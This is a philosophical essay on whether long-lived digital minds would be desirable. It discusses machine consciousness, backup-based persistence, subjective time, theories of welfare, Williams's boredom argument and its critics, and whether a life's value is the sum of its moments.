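# How to judge whether a future of long-lived digital minds would be good

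## What are long-lived digital minds, and what does it mean to call their future desirable?

A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, meaning that it feels like something to be that system, just as it feels like something to taste chocolate or scrape a knee. Nobody has shown that one exists. Philosophers and forecasters are interested in digital minds anyway, because software does not age as a body does and anyone with the hardware can copy it. A future with digital minds might therefore contain a great many of them, and some might live for thousands or millions of years. People are quick to answer yes or no when asked whether such a future would be desirable, but they are often answering different questions.

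*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts, most of whom thought digital minds possible in principle, applied the term to both AI systems and simulated brains but excluded any system without experience, however intelligent. An emulation is a digital mind that engineers would make by copying the working structure of a particular human brain into software. Copying the structure is a stricter requirement than copying the behaviour, as *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains with the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the structure of the brain that wrote it. An emulation reproduces the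 brain processes that cause behaviour, so it would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

Present methods are far from being able to emulate a human brain. As of September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues could cite several complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit-fly brains, but they knew of no method that could record every spike from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Neuroscientists also don't know which biological details a faithful copy would need.

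Much of the wider discussion uses a looser picture from *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His digital people are like us, except that they can copy themselves, run faster or slower than a brain, and live in virtual surroundings that they or somebody else controls. He thinks freedom from ageing is "small potatoes" beside the economic growth and political control that the technology would allow. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that digital people are conscious.

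### Whether a computer can have experiences

Most of the argument depends on that assumption, which is disputed. Computational functionalists hold that anything running the right computation has a mind and experiences, whatever it is made of. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) breaks the functionalist case into several claims that a critic can contest separately, including the claim that the brain's dynamics are computable. If all of the claims hold, silicon can have mental states. Functionalists also have to accept the odd consequence that if the citizens of a nation passed signals to one another exactly as neurons do, the nation as a whole would feel pleasure and pain. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) takes this example from the philosopher Ned Block.

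Biological naturalists think that life matters for consciousness and that computation alone is not enough. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He considers real artificial consciousness unlikely along current trajectories, but more plausible as AI becomes more brain-like or life-like.

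Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, imagine a patient whose surgeons replace a part of the brain that is crucial for consciousness with a chip that processes information in exactly the same way. The patient behaves as before and insists on being conscious. A naturalist who thinks that living material matters in itself, whatever it does, has to say that the patient's experience may have changed or disappeared, though no experiment could ever confirm this. A naturalist who thinks that living tissue processes information in ways no chip can match is making a claim that can be tested, provided someone identifies the process and shows that consciousness varies with it. Klatzmann and Doerig find little evidence of that kind so far, but they grant that the untestable version could be true. This makes a digital future harder to judge, because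 the value of a whole civilisation might then depend on a fact that no one can measure.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort 14 objections to functionalism into those that leave digital consciousness possible, those that make it improbable in practice, and those that rule it out. They disagree among themselves about which objections succeed. They advise dividing one's confidence among the objections and seeing how much remains for the possibility that digital minds are real. Any judgment about the value of such minds depends on that remaining confidence.

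Suppose the sceptics are right and people build the systems anyway. *The importance of getting digital consciousness right*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how this could happen. Companies sell artificial friends that profess feelings as vehemently as we do. Customers believe them, the law and the market adapt to that belief, and after a generation few people want to hear that half of those they know have no experiences. Nobody has a reason to create true consciousness, so engineers produce the appearance of it in the easiest way. The result is a civilisation that seems full of projects and affection but has no one in it to enjoy them. The essay describes most of this as speculative, and the chain of events is a guess. It is much more certain that, if welfare requires experience, such a civilisation contains no welfare, however long it lasts.

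### How a digital mind could outlast its hardware

A human mind stops when its brain stops. A digital mind, if there can be one, is physically a pattern of stored values that a processor keeps updating, and that pattern can be copied to other hardware. Its operators can save the complete state every night. If the machine fails, they can load the last copy into another machine, and the mind loses at most a day. They can also move the mind to a new machine when the old one wears out.

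Small faults are a bigger problem because they build up over centuries. Engineers already deal with them by storing information redundantly. In the simplest scheme, a computer stores three copies of each bit and uses the majority value. If each copy flips with probability *p* before the next check, the majority is wrong with probability of about 3*p*², so an error rate of one in a million falls to about three in a trillion.

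The same reasoning works for whole sites. If *n* data centres each hold a copy of the mind, each has an independent risk *p* of being destroyed in any year, and the surviving sites replace the lost copies before the next year begins, then the yearly risk of losing every copy is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 1 percent, the mind lasts 100 years on average with one site and ten billion years with five.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would let people preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values without loss. With AGI, they argue, people could also build institutions that would competently pursue those values for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They claim only that values could last this long, but the argument applies fairly directly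 to digital minds. A digital mind is also information that a computer can store exactly, and an institution of this kind could provide the power, repairs and protection it needs for as long as it runs.

Several things would still limit such a life. Computers need energy, and a mind stops when its supply runs out. Accidents are a worse threat than the formula suggests, because *p*ⁿ holds only for independent risks, and a war or a software flaw common to every copy could destroy all five sites at once. Whoever owns the servers a mind runs on can also delete it deliberately, and extra backups do not help if one owner controls them all.

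Changes to the mind's own code are a subtler limit. Error correction protects against accidental changes but not intended ones, such as learning and self-editing, so the storage system will preserve even a disastrous edit. A mind could alter itself in small steps until it no longer wanted to continue, or no longer could. Its keepers could prevent this by freezing it, but then it would not be living a life. They could also keep resetting it. Karnofsky describes virtual communities that return to an earlier state, people included, whenever certain things start to change, such as who holds power. He finds this disturbing, though he notes that the same device could protect basic rights. Backups also leave open whether a mind would still be the same individual after a reset, or after a million years of ordinary change.

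To persist indefinitely is to go on living with no fixed end, which is different from living for an infinite time. With a constant yearly risk *h*, however small, the average lifespan is 1/*h* years and the chance of surviving *N* years is (1 − *h*)ᴺ, which shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, so the five data centres eventually fail. For any real chance of living for ever, the yearly risk would have to fall fast enough that the risks of all future years add up to a finite sum. Halving the risk every year would be enough, but reducing it to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its starting level would not, because that sum grows without limit. The energy would also have to last for ever. Even the trillions of years in *AGI and lock-in* are a finite span, so an argument that works only for infinite lives does not apply to a life of that length.

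### Calendar time and subjective time

Years on the calendar are a poor measure of how much living a digital mind does. Subjective time is time as the mind experiences it, and for a mind that runs at a steady speed the conversion is a multiplication:

subjective time = speed relative to a human brain × calendar time

A mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human for a million calendar years lives a billion subjective years. At that speed, an 80-year human life takes 29 days. Karnofsky mentions speed-ups of thousands or even millions of times. At a million times human speed, 80 years pass in 42 minutes, so a mind could have many lifetimes of experience in hours, as Mogensen, Saad and Butlin describe in *Digital Minds*. Minds can also run slowly to save money. At a thousandth of human speed, a mind lives only a thousand subjective years in a million calendar years.

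The risk from wars, power cuts and hostile owners builds up over calendar time, however fast a mind runs. A mind with no backup and a 1 percent yearly risk of destruction can expect to last about a century, but at 1,000 times human speed that century contains 100,000 subjective years. Very long subjective lives therefore require fast hardware and a reasonably stable century, not institutions that last for geological ages. A fixed budget of computation still limits a mind's subjective lifespan, because a faster mind uses it up sooner.

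The multiplication assumes that experience speeds up in proportion to the processor. Campero and colleagues include among the objections they collect the idea that physical time itself constrains conscious experience. If so, a faster machine may not yield proportionally more experience. Even where the multiplication holds, it gives only the amount of experience. Some of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed thought that faster hardware would let a mind accumulate far more welfare per calendar year, while others doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power.

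### Good for the mind, good for the world, right to choose

"Desirable" can mean at least three things here: that the life is good for the one who lives it, that the world is better for containing it, or that we should choose to bring it about. Philosophers call the first "welfare", and welfare over a whole life is "lifetime welfare".

A life can be good for the mind living it and still make the world worse. Suppose a dictator uploads himself, stops ageing and rules contentedly for a million years, using software that resets his subjects whenever they organise against him. His life may go very well for him, but it makes the world much worse. A less extreme example is a mind whose hardware uses energy that could have supported several happier minds.

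Deciding whether to create digital minds raises considerations beyond how well their lives would go. An example is the case that Mogensen and colleagues call willing servitude, in which engineers design conscious minds that are truly happy serving people and enthusiastically consent to it. The servants' lives go well by their own standards, and one could argue that each happy servant adds something good to the world. Many people still feel that it would be wrong to make them. Mogensen and colleagues share this worry but admit that it is hard to explain satisfactorily why it would be wrong. There may be no good explanation, and the feeling may be mistaken. Even so, someone can agree that the servants are happy and still sensibly ask whether anyone should create them.

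Choosing a future also means acting under uncertainty, sometimes irreversibly. Karnofsky thinks a future of digital people could be very good or very bad, and that how people first set it up could irreversibly determine which. Someone could think the good version would be wonderful and still refuse to take the risk yet. The choice also depends on who would benefit, because a dying woman who wants to continue as an emulation has a claim on us that a mind nobody has designed does not, even if their lives would go equally well.

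### What makes a life go well

Theories of welfare fall into three main families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasant experience and lacks unpleasant experience. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are satisfied. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Their lists usually include knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure.

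The three views mostly agree about ordinary lives, since people tend to want friends and enjoy having them. They disagree more about digital minds, as in the case of Mara, an emulated botanist with a half-finished book and a brother she is fond of. Her operators alter her code so that she feels intense, unvarying pleasure for a billion subjective years, during which she learns nothing, finishes nothing and speaks to nobody.

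To a hedonist, this is a superb life, and every further year makes it better by the same amount. Desire theorists first have to decide which desires count. If the alteration left Mara wanting only for the pleasure to continue, she gets exactly what she wants for a billion years. If her earlier wishes also count, her life fails by a standard she once held, because she never finishes her book or visits her brother. If the alteration removed all her desires, the billion years add nothing, since she has none left to satisfy. Desire theorists would have far less reason to object if Mara had asked for the alteration knowing what it would do.

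Objective-list theorists think Mara has a vast amount of one good, pleasure, and lacks the others. Their verdict on her life depends on how goods combine. If pleasure adds to the total, a billion years of it will outweigh the knowledge and friendships of any human life. If a good life needs some of each good, no amount of pleasure makes up for the lack, and Mara's life is as poor after a billion years as it was after ten. These disagreements widen as her life gets longer. After a decade of bliss, a hedonist and a list theorist may differ only modestly about how well Mara is doing, but the hedonist's total keeps growing, while the list theorist's may not.

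Theories of welfare also differ on whether welfare requires consciousness. Hedonists must say that it does. Some desire theorists and list theorists can disagree, if a machine that feels nothing can still have preferences or possess knowledge. Caviola and Saad asked their experts how likely it was that a computer system could have a capacity for welfare without a capacity for experience. The fifty who answered gave a median of 10 percent and a mean of 19.7 percent. These figures deserve little weight, because several respondents had never considered the question, and those who insisted that welfare requires experience said almost nothing about the published arguments against that view. If those arguments are sound, the civilisation of unfeeling machines may contain lives that go well or badly, and hedonists would fail to count them.

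## Would a life without a fixed end be good for the one who lives it?

If a digital mind has experiences and its operators can keep it running for thousands of years, it might come to wish they would stop. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument for expecting this in his 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case", and most later writers on the value of a very long life have started from it. Williams was writing about humans who never age, so some of his assumptions may not hold for a mind in a computer.

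### Williams's argument from boredom

Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek. A sixteenth-century court physician tests an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos, and it gives her 300 extra years. Williams gives her age as 342, which *Immortality, Boredom, and Standing for Something* (Beglin, 2020) corrects to 347. For most of that time she has had the body of a 42-year-old. She is a celebrated singer, but nothing interests or pleases her any more. She says that singing and silence are the same in the end. When she is due another dose, she refuses it and dies, and a young woman destroys the recipe while some older men protest.

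Williams thought that anyone with a human character would end up like Elina. He also thought that death is usually a misfortune, and he explained both beliefs by what people want. Many desires are conditional on being alive. A woman who expects to live wants her bad tooth treated, but she doesn't want to live so that she can go to the dentist. A categorical desire, such as wanting to bring up her daughter or finish a book, gives her a reason to live. Williams argued that such desires must exist because people sometimes consider suicide and decide against it. A desire they have only on the assumption that they will be alive could not settle that question.

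Gorman (2016) explains in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* that a person usually has several categorical desires, the desires that give her a reason to live, and can lose some of them without losing that reason. Williams thought that someone who seriously asks whether to go on living has to want something besides staying alive. Death is bad for people because it thwarts their categorical desires, and a life that outlasts all of those desires has gone on too long.

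Williams held that a future life is worth wanting only if it meets two conditions, which the philosopher John Martin Fischer later named. The identity condition requires the person who survives to be the same person who now makes the choice. The attractiveness condition requires the future life to serve aims she has now.

Williams thought that nobody could meet both conditions indefinitely. Take Mara, the emulated botanist, and suppose that nobody has tampered with her pleasures. If her character stays the same, she will seek out and care about only a limited range of things, and given enough time she will have done them all. If her character changes so much that she cares about a new range of things, the later Mara may be delighted with her life, but the present Mara has little reason to want that life, because it serves none of her present aims. Williams made much the same argument about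 a series of lives with the memory wiped between them. He said that a person cannot connect her present aims with what happens in the next life, so she has no reason to want it.

*Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene 2017) points out that the argument does not require living for ever, only living long enough to use up what one character can enjoy. It therefore applies to minds that persist indefinitely, and fast ones could reach that point quite soon. At 1,000 times human speed, a digital mind would live through Elina's 342 years in about 125 days. But Williams gave no general estimate of how long it takes to exhaust a character, and a finite range of interests could last someone ten million years.

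Williams also based his claim on facts about human psychology, which makes it more worrying for emulations than for other digital minds. An emulation inherits whatever makes people tire of things. An AI system might have a much wider range of interests than any human, or no capacity for boredom, depending on how its engineers built it.

### Whether pleasures and projects run out

Fischer replied that some pleasures are repeatable. In a 2014 paper, he and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin give the examples of doing mathematics, eating fine food, listening to beautiful music and having sex. They suspect that Williams pictured a person's projects as the books in a large library, which an immortal reader must eventually finish. Fischer also asks why an unending life should have to be free of boredom, when people with ordinary lives get bored without concluding that they have no reason to live.

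The strength of Williams's argument depends largely on what sort of boredom he meant. Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa, who also defend the possibility of a meaningful immortal life, have discussed how different types of boredom affect his argument. Gorman sorts boredom by whether it concerns one thing or everything, and by whether it passes. A viewer who is sick of a television series after four episodes may enjoy it again next week, whereas a coin collector may lose interest in coins for good. On a dull Sunday nothing appeals, but the feeling is usually gone by Monday. Elina's boredom covers everything and never lifts, because there is nothing left that she could come to care about. If Williams feared that kind of boredom, Fischer's examples of dull afternoons are not evidence against his argument.

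Repeatable pleasures don't obviously help Elina either. According to Gorman, people get bored when they run short of interest rather than pleasure. Being interested in a film involves noticing, judging and remembering things in it, and working out what to make of them. After a hundred viewings the film is as good as ever, but the viewer has no new way of engaging with it.

This is persuasive about films but less so about warm baths, which people don't try to interpret. Greene describes someone who walks at dawn, gardens for a couple of hours and has dinner with a glass of wine on a balcony at sunset. Some people seem happy with days like that for decades, and it isn't clear that they would have to tire of them. Williams could answer that the gardener's desires are conditional, so that he wants his wine only if he will be alive to drink it. But an old man who hopes for one more spring in his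 garden does seem to want to live for it. The philosopher Connie Rosati points out that the same thing can be the object of both kinds of desire, and simple pleasures are a good example. Fischer's reply probably works for some temperaments.

Other critics object to what Williams says about change. Aaron Smuts notes that people replace their categorical desires throughout their lives. A new project begins before the old one ends, and the person never loses touch with herself, even if by seventy she has stopped caring about almost everything she cared about at twenty. It is hard to see why such a life would become impossible just because it went on longer.

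Gorman accepts that a person's desires can be completely replaced over time and gives Williams a better argument. On this reading, the two conditions limit which new desires a person can acquire, given who she is now. She cannot take an interest in something just because she needs an interest. An air passenger wants to find her seat only because she wants to get to London, and someone who takes up tennis purely to escape emptiness likewise wants to play only as a means to that escape. If Mara's past shapes what she can genuinely come to care about, she might move from one project to the next and eventually find that nothing she can still take up appeals to her. This might happen even if the world contained infinitely many worthwhile pursuits.

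Williams's conclusion depends on everyone eventually becoming bored, which Gorman disputes. A painter who wants to paint her best picture yet can want the same thing again after she succeeds, and the next attempt will pose new problems. Someone else may want to do one good deed every day, and new occasions for it will keep arising. These desires are less likely to run out than a musician's desire to master every instrument. The musician would have to keep inventing new instruments, and would soon lose interest in minor variations such as a trumpet with a slightly longer bell.

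Some people might enjoy living for ever, but Gorman argues that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them, because a person could find out only by living far longer than anyone has. Loving art at forty is weak evidence that someone will still love it at forty thousand. If an immortal life is infinitely good for those who stay interested and infinitely bad for those who don't, nobody can use standard decision theory to decide whether to take the bet, and Gorman recommends great caution.

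The stakes are finite for a digital mind that persists indefinitely, so ordinary arithmetic works again. Suppose an engaged year is worth +1, a bored year −1, and an ordinary human life 100 in total. If a mind is offered a million years that will be either all engaged or all bored, instead of an ordinary human life, it should accept if its chance of staying engaged is above 50.005 percent. The value of the ordinary life hardly affects that threshold, so the decision depends almost entirely on the chance of staying engaged, which nobody knows how to estimate. The downside would be much smaller if the mind could end its life once the boredom proved permanent.

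Elina's trouble may also have come more from the number of attachments she had accumulated than from running out of new experiences. *Should I Choose to Never Die?* (Beglin, 2017) illustrates this with the film *Her*, in which Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an artificially intelligent operating system, and then learns that she is in love with 641 others. Samantha can manage that many relationships, but Theodore feels that theirs occupies a smaller place in her life than it does in his. Beglin suggests that a very long life would have the same effect, with the relationships coming one after another instead of all at once. A person can dedicate her life to a marriage or a cause partly because she has time for few others. If she had hundreds of marriages, none could be what her life was about, and once she noticed this she might find it hard to commit to anyone. A digital mind could face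 both problems, since it might have many relationships at once and thousands more over time.

Beglin doesn't think that this would ruin every long life. A marriage can matter completely to someone now without being central to her whole history. People can also dedicate themselves to activities that are never completed, such as pursuing justice or trying to understand the world. He is less hopeful about such lives than many of Williams's critics are. In his 2020 paper he observes that one can promote justice only by helping particular people, who may start to look like instalments of an endless task. But a widow who remarries need not love her second husband less than her first, and it's hard to say after how many marriages that would stop being true. Very long lives would probably lose one kind of significance that mortals prize, but they wouldn't necessarily be bad.

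Under Beglin's test, someone who has the chance to become immortal should accept only if they cannot seriously imagine becoming bored. Most people would fail this test. But Beglin has in mind a permanent inability to die, where a mistake would last forever. A digital mind that can still die could reasonably accept a longer life with less assurance that it won't become bored.

### Greene's model of a desirable very long life

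Greene describes a life that he thinks would avoid these problems. A philosophy professor has lived for a very long time, though she isn't sure how long. She remembers her life back to a certain point, in less detail the further back she goes. Her contract has 50 years to run, and after that she expects to do something else, but she doesn't know what. She may die one day, and she is certain that she will eventually forget the people she now cares about. Apart from its length, her life is much like the one many people already have.

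Greene bases his first argument for this sort of life on medicine, because he distrusts appeals to what it would feel like. Burley (2009), in *Immortality and Meaning*, likewise thinks that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. Depression often involves something close to a loss of categorical desire, and doctors treat it by changing the physical properties of the patient's brain. When the treatment works, nobody thinks the patient has become a different person.

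He then assumes physicalism, which he takes to mean that there is no mental difference without a physical difference. This doesn't quite guarantee that someone who controls the brain controls the mind, because a physical change might make no mental difference. But even physicalists who don't reduce the mind to the brain accept that mental states and brain states are correlated. So anyone who could produce every possible brain state could also produce every possible mental state, including keen interest in the hundred-thousandth sunrise. To prove that boredom is inevitable, a critic would have to show that no one can remain the same person over time without eventually having the brain states that underlie boredom, and Greene knows of no good argument for that.

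Someone might object that getting bored by repetition is part of a person's character, so without the boredom Mara would no longer be herself. Greene replies that Mara can keep the tendency to get bored, since she would get bored if nobody intervened, even though her technicians make sure she never does. The objection therefore works only if she must actually get bored to be herself, which is very hard to believe.

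Greene's other proposal concerns memory. Repetition bores people because they remember the earlier occasions, so boredom depends on how repetitive life seems, not on how repetitive it is. A diner who has forgotten her last visit to a restaurant can order the same dish and find it new. Williams wrote as if people who lived for ever would forget nothing, and considered forgetting only as a complete loss of memory between one life and the next. Greene prefers a memory like our own, which is fairly accurate about the recent past and fades gradually. Each stage of life then shares some memories with the next, and on many theories of identity that is enough to make it one person's life.

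Suppose that memories last *M* years and that a person takes *C* years to work through everything she enjoys before she starts again. If *C* is greater than *M*, nothing ever seems to her to repeat. With memories that last 200 years and a cycle of 500, she could repeat the cycle a million times and each experience would still seem new, even if her character never changed. Williams had assumed that a person with a fixed character and a finite range of interests must eventually run out of them, but if her memory fades in this way, she never seems to herself to have done so.

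Forgetting may not work as smoothly as this. Gorman points out that memory is selective, and that a person may be least likely to forget the most interesting parts of a pursuit. A clever immortal would also guess that she had forgotten things. Even if, like Greene's professor, she doesn't know her exact age, she knows that she is very old and that only so many things suit her. She can infer that she has probably already mastered the piano she now longs to learn, and then grown sick of it. Some people would enjoy the lessons anyway, while others would find them futile, and nobody knows in advance how she would react.

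Forgetting also undermines the projects that seemed most likely to last. The painter who wants to surpass her best work has to keep her skill and remember what that work was. If she loses both every few centuries, she keeps starting over as a beginner. She could keep the skill and forget only the episodes, but then forgetting would restore less of painting's freshness. A mind that lives long enough may have to choose between progress and novelty in each of its projects.

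A digital mind could carry out parts of this plan more easily than a human. Psychiatric drugs affect large parts of the brain and often have side effects. In an emulation, technicians could in principle change a few stored values and restore last night's backup if the result was bad. They could also test the change on a copy first, although the copy would be another mind, and it would suffer if they were wrong. But they wouldn't know which of the numbers in Mara's brain make up her boredom, even if they could rewrite all of them. Greene can set this difficulty aside because he asks only whether a very long life could be desirable in principle.

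A faithful emulation would forget just as the original brain did. An AI system that keeps complete records of its past is closer to the immortals Williams imagined. Its designers would have to build forgetting in, though they could choose the rate. But even if a digital mind forgot, its old states might survive in an archive, where it could look up whether it had ever played the piano. To stay ignorant, it would have to leave the archive closed or let someone else control access to it, and whoever controlled access would have a good deal of power over the mind.

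### Does editing cure the problem or hide it?

Williams wrote that one could keep an immortal man content by removing the awareness of other times and possibilities that would have made him discontented, but he rejected this easy version of the cure. He thought of Elina's sort of boredom as something like a perception that makes a person aware her relation to the world around her has become poor. If he was right, deleting the feeling would remove her awareness of the problem without fixing it.

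Whether that comparison is fair depends on what the editors change. Suppose that after ten thousand years Mara can no longer care about plants or anything else. If her operators blocked only the feeling of boredom, she would still want nothing enough to live for it. A hedonist would say she is better off because an unpleasant feeling is gone. By Williams's standard, she would have no more reason to keep living than before.

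The operators could instead restore her ability to take an interest, so that she goes back to her plants and finds new questions. Successful treatment for depression does something similar, and few people would say that it merely hides the problem. Beglin reads Williams as worrying about our ability to engage with the world, not about a shortage of things worth engaging with. If Mara was bored because she had lost that ability, restoring it would be a real cure. But if her boredom was accurate, and she had already got everything out of botany that someone like her could get, her new enthusiasm would resemble that of a man on a drug who is fascinated by a page he has read ten thousand times.

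Editing could still expand what she can perceive and think about. It might let her see the ultraviolet patterns on petals, or give her enough working memory to think about a whole forest at once. On Gorman's account of interest, she would have new ways of engaging with plants, so her boredom would end for a good reason. This is probably the most attractive use of editing, and the one least available to humans. It also brings back Williams's worry about change, because after enough of these edits Mara may have little in common with the woman who wanted to finish her book. She may accept that if each step makes sense to her when she takes it. Williams allowed that someone might regain an interest in a distant future if she could see the series of changes leading to it.

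The editor's motives also matter. An interest that a technician installs could feel genuine, unlike the tennis that someone takes up out of desperation. But a company that owned Mara could use the same technique to make her love cataloguing seeds for its customers, and she might not be able to tell whether the change was made for her benefit or the company's. Her contentment would then be poor evidence that her operators were acting for her good.

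Greene also argues that a very long life can be at least as good as a short one, even if a life of managed contentment would be worthless. In Greene's example, you live exactly the life you are going to live, but instead of dying you retire to a machine that keeps you euphoric for a very long time. The euphoria may have no value, but it doesn't spoil what you did beforehand any more than death would have. The argument seems sound, but it doesn't show that the extra time is worth having, and Mara's billion years of unvarying pleasure would meet the low standard it sets.

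### Losing what one values

Mitchell-Yellin (2021), in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, now thinks both sides have concentrated on the wrong danger. He proposes to talk about values where Williams talked about desires. Someone who wants a watch should stop wanting it once she has it, but if she values the watch, she continues to think it good, feel bad when it gets scratched, see reasons to take care of it and want to protect it. Mitchell-Yellin also gives the examples of a lifelong Red Sox fan who still agonises over every October defeat, and a woman who married at eighteen and, in her eighties, holds her husband's hand as he dies.

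But valuing something requires that it still exist. Once a recycling plant has melted the watch, its owner can miss it and treasure the memory, but she can no longer look after it. Anyone who lives long enough will outlive many of the people, places and kinds of work they value. Mitchell-Yellin considers this a more serious problem for a long life than repetition.

He is surely right that the danger is real and that the debate has neglected it. He is less convincing when he plays down the danger of repetition, because his examples come from lives of eighty years or so, and he concedes that it's unclear what they show about much longer ones. Bereaved people also usually find new things to value. Loss would make a life meaningless only if it happened faster than the person could find new things to value, and Gorman thinks the ability to find them might eventually fail. A long life could therefore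 go wrong through a combination of the two, as old attachments are lost and new ones become harder to form.

Digital minds would have some protection from loss. A virtual garden needn't die, and friends who are also digital could last as long as Mara does. How long she has her human friends would depend heavily on her speed. If she runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain, a friend with 50 years left will be there for 50,000 of her subjective years, but she will wait nearly three subjective hours for a reply that takes him ten seconds. If she runs at a thousandth of human speed, he will be dead in about 18 of her days. She would lose least by living among minds of her own speed, in surroundings that they control and can preserve. But a world that never loses anything may offer less that is new. Somebody who lives for one good deed a day needs the world to keep changing, so too much protection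 from loss could bring boredom back.

### Whether valuing needs scarce time

Samuel Scheffler has a different objection, which would apply even to an immortal who was never bored and never lost a friend. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) he argues that people value things as they do because their time is limited and they have to decide what is worth doing. Beings who could not die would have no concept of loss, illness, harm or danger, he thinks, and so could not value health or safety as we do. He says the same of creativity, humour and solidarity, and he doubts that immortals could even make decisions in our sense. Some thirty years earlier, the philosopher Richard Wollheim wrote that an immortal would no longer have to choose between activities, only decide which to do first.

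Strictly, Scheffler's objection concerns lives that cannot end, and a digital mind can still die. Suppose Mara, a digital mind, has a 1 percent risk of being destroyed each year. If she puts off a pleasure for a century, she has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving to enjoy it, so she has good reason to decide now what matters to her. If she kept copies in five independent data centres and replaced any lost copy within the year, her chance of being destroyed within the century would fall to about one in a hundred million. Her time would still be scarce in theory, but she could safely ignore this. Copying might further weaken the pressure to choose, because a mind torn between two careers could make a copy and pursue both, although each copy would still have only one. The objection therefore does matter for the best-protected minds.

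Greene asks what exactly Scheffler is claiming. If he means that immortals couldn't have the experience of valuing things, then time would only have to seem scarce for them to have it. An immortal who thought she might die could value things just as we do, and a digital mind that cannot foresee what will happen to its hardware would be in a similar state. Scheffler must therefore mean that valuing would be inappropriate unless time alive were really scarce, and that no other scarcity could take its place, though Greene thinks several could.

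One of them comes from near bias, the common preference for having good things soon and bad things late. A long life does not require someone to treat all times alike, as Wollheim's immortal does. Someone who gives no weight to anything more than a thousand years away will choose much as if she had a thousand years to live. She has to ask how badly she wants each thing, because she cannot fit everything into the period she cares about.

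Many philosophers consider near bias irrational, and Greene himself has co-written a paper against time bias. But he thinks a very limited form of near bias might be rational for beings with infinite lives, because those who are completely neutral about time face what the economist Tjalling Koopmans called the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Suppose an immortal is saving up for a treat that gets 2 percent better with each year she waits. If she is neutral about time, waiting another year is always the better choice, so she never has the treat. If she discounts future pleasures by 3 percent a year, she enjoys it now. A discount of 1 percent wouldn't be enough, so how much bias she needs depends on how much she gains by waiting.

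Near bias explains how an immortal could make real choices, but it is less clear that it gives her anything to lose. If she puts off learning the violin for two thousand years, learning it then has no value to her now, even though she will still be able to learn it when the time comes. Greene believes that near bias could preserve concepts such as loss and danger. Scheffler could fairly reply that her losses are only a matter of how she looks at the future.

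Niko Kolodny, who edited Scheffler's book, offers a simpler reason for doubt. Small children care intensely about getting their parents' attention, controlling what happens around them and learning new skills, yet they have little grasp of death, especially their own. This is good evidence that people can value things without knowing that they will die. It is weaker evidence that a society of immortals would value things, because children do have limited lives and learn much of what to care about from adults who know that they will die.

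A better source of scarcity lies outside the immortal's own life. Greene suggests that people who live forever could devote themselves to mortals, whose time is short and whose lives have value by Scheffler's own account. The same applies to anything else that lasts only for a limited time. Mitchell-Yellin's point about loss supports this, because if valued things disappear, it matters when somebody acts. If Mara's brother is mortal and has a week left to live, she has only that week to visit him, even if she then lives for another ten billion years.

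## Does a longer life keep adding value, and is it still one life?

Suppose Mara, the emulated botanist, has lived happily for a thousand years without getting bored, and her operators offer her a thousand more. Whether the extra years would make her life better, perhaps twice as good, depends on how the welfare of separate moments combines into the welfare of a whole life. It also depends on whether the woman who enjoys the last of those years would still be Mara.

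### Adding up moments or judging the whole

Atomists about lifetime welfare hold that how well a life goes depends only on how well its moments go, not on their order. The simplest atomist view is that a life's welfare is the sum of the welfare in its moments. Holists think this sum leaves something out.

Much of the debate over whether a life's value is just the sum of its moments starts from a pair of lives in David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991). One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and rises through years of setbacks to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then slides through disasters in midlife to a miserable old age. Each good stretch in one life matches an equally good stretch in the other, so the sums are equal. Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better.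 He claims only that this judgment is reasonable, not that it is correct, but simply adding up the moments would rule it out from the start.

He also points out that we don't judge the life in a biography by adding up its good and bad periods. Nobody who has read the opening chapters about a happy childhood thinks they limit how badly the rest could go. If adding were correct, a happy childhood would permanently count in the life's favor, and each later misfortune would only subtract from that.

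Velleman thinks the value that a success adds to a life depends on how it relates to earlier events, not simply on how late it comes. A politician who had to choose between ten years of success in his thirties and ten in his fifties, knowing nothing else about his life, would probably be indifferent. He would care if he learned that the later success would result from a long struggle. He would also care whether his struggle ended in high office or in a lottery win, even if both left him equally happy from day to day, because the lottery win would make the struggle pointless. Velleman concludes that people have separate interests in doing well at each moment and in having a good life, and that no formula converts one into the other. There might be some bad turns in a life that no number of pleasant years could make up for.

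Atomists suspect that readers comparing the two lives imagine, without realizing it, an old man's misery as worse than a child's, so the lives they imagine no longer have equal total welfare. Hersch and Weltman (2023), in *A new well-being atomism*, argue that a better account of momentary welfare can capture the value that a life's story seemed to add.

Guy Fletcher's *All's Well That Ends Well?* raises a harder problem for holists. If an upward slope makes a life better, parents have some reason to make the beginning of their child's life worse. A couple who can't affect how their child's adult life will go could move from a nice town to a dull one so that the childhood will be slightly less good, but they seem to have no reason at all to do this. The problem is more pressing for digital minds, because their makers may control exactly how they start, and would have some reason to make a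 mind's first century worse if an upward slope benefits it.

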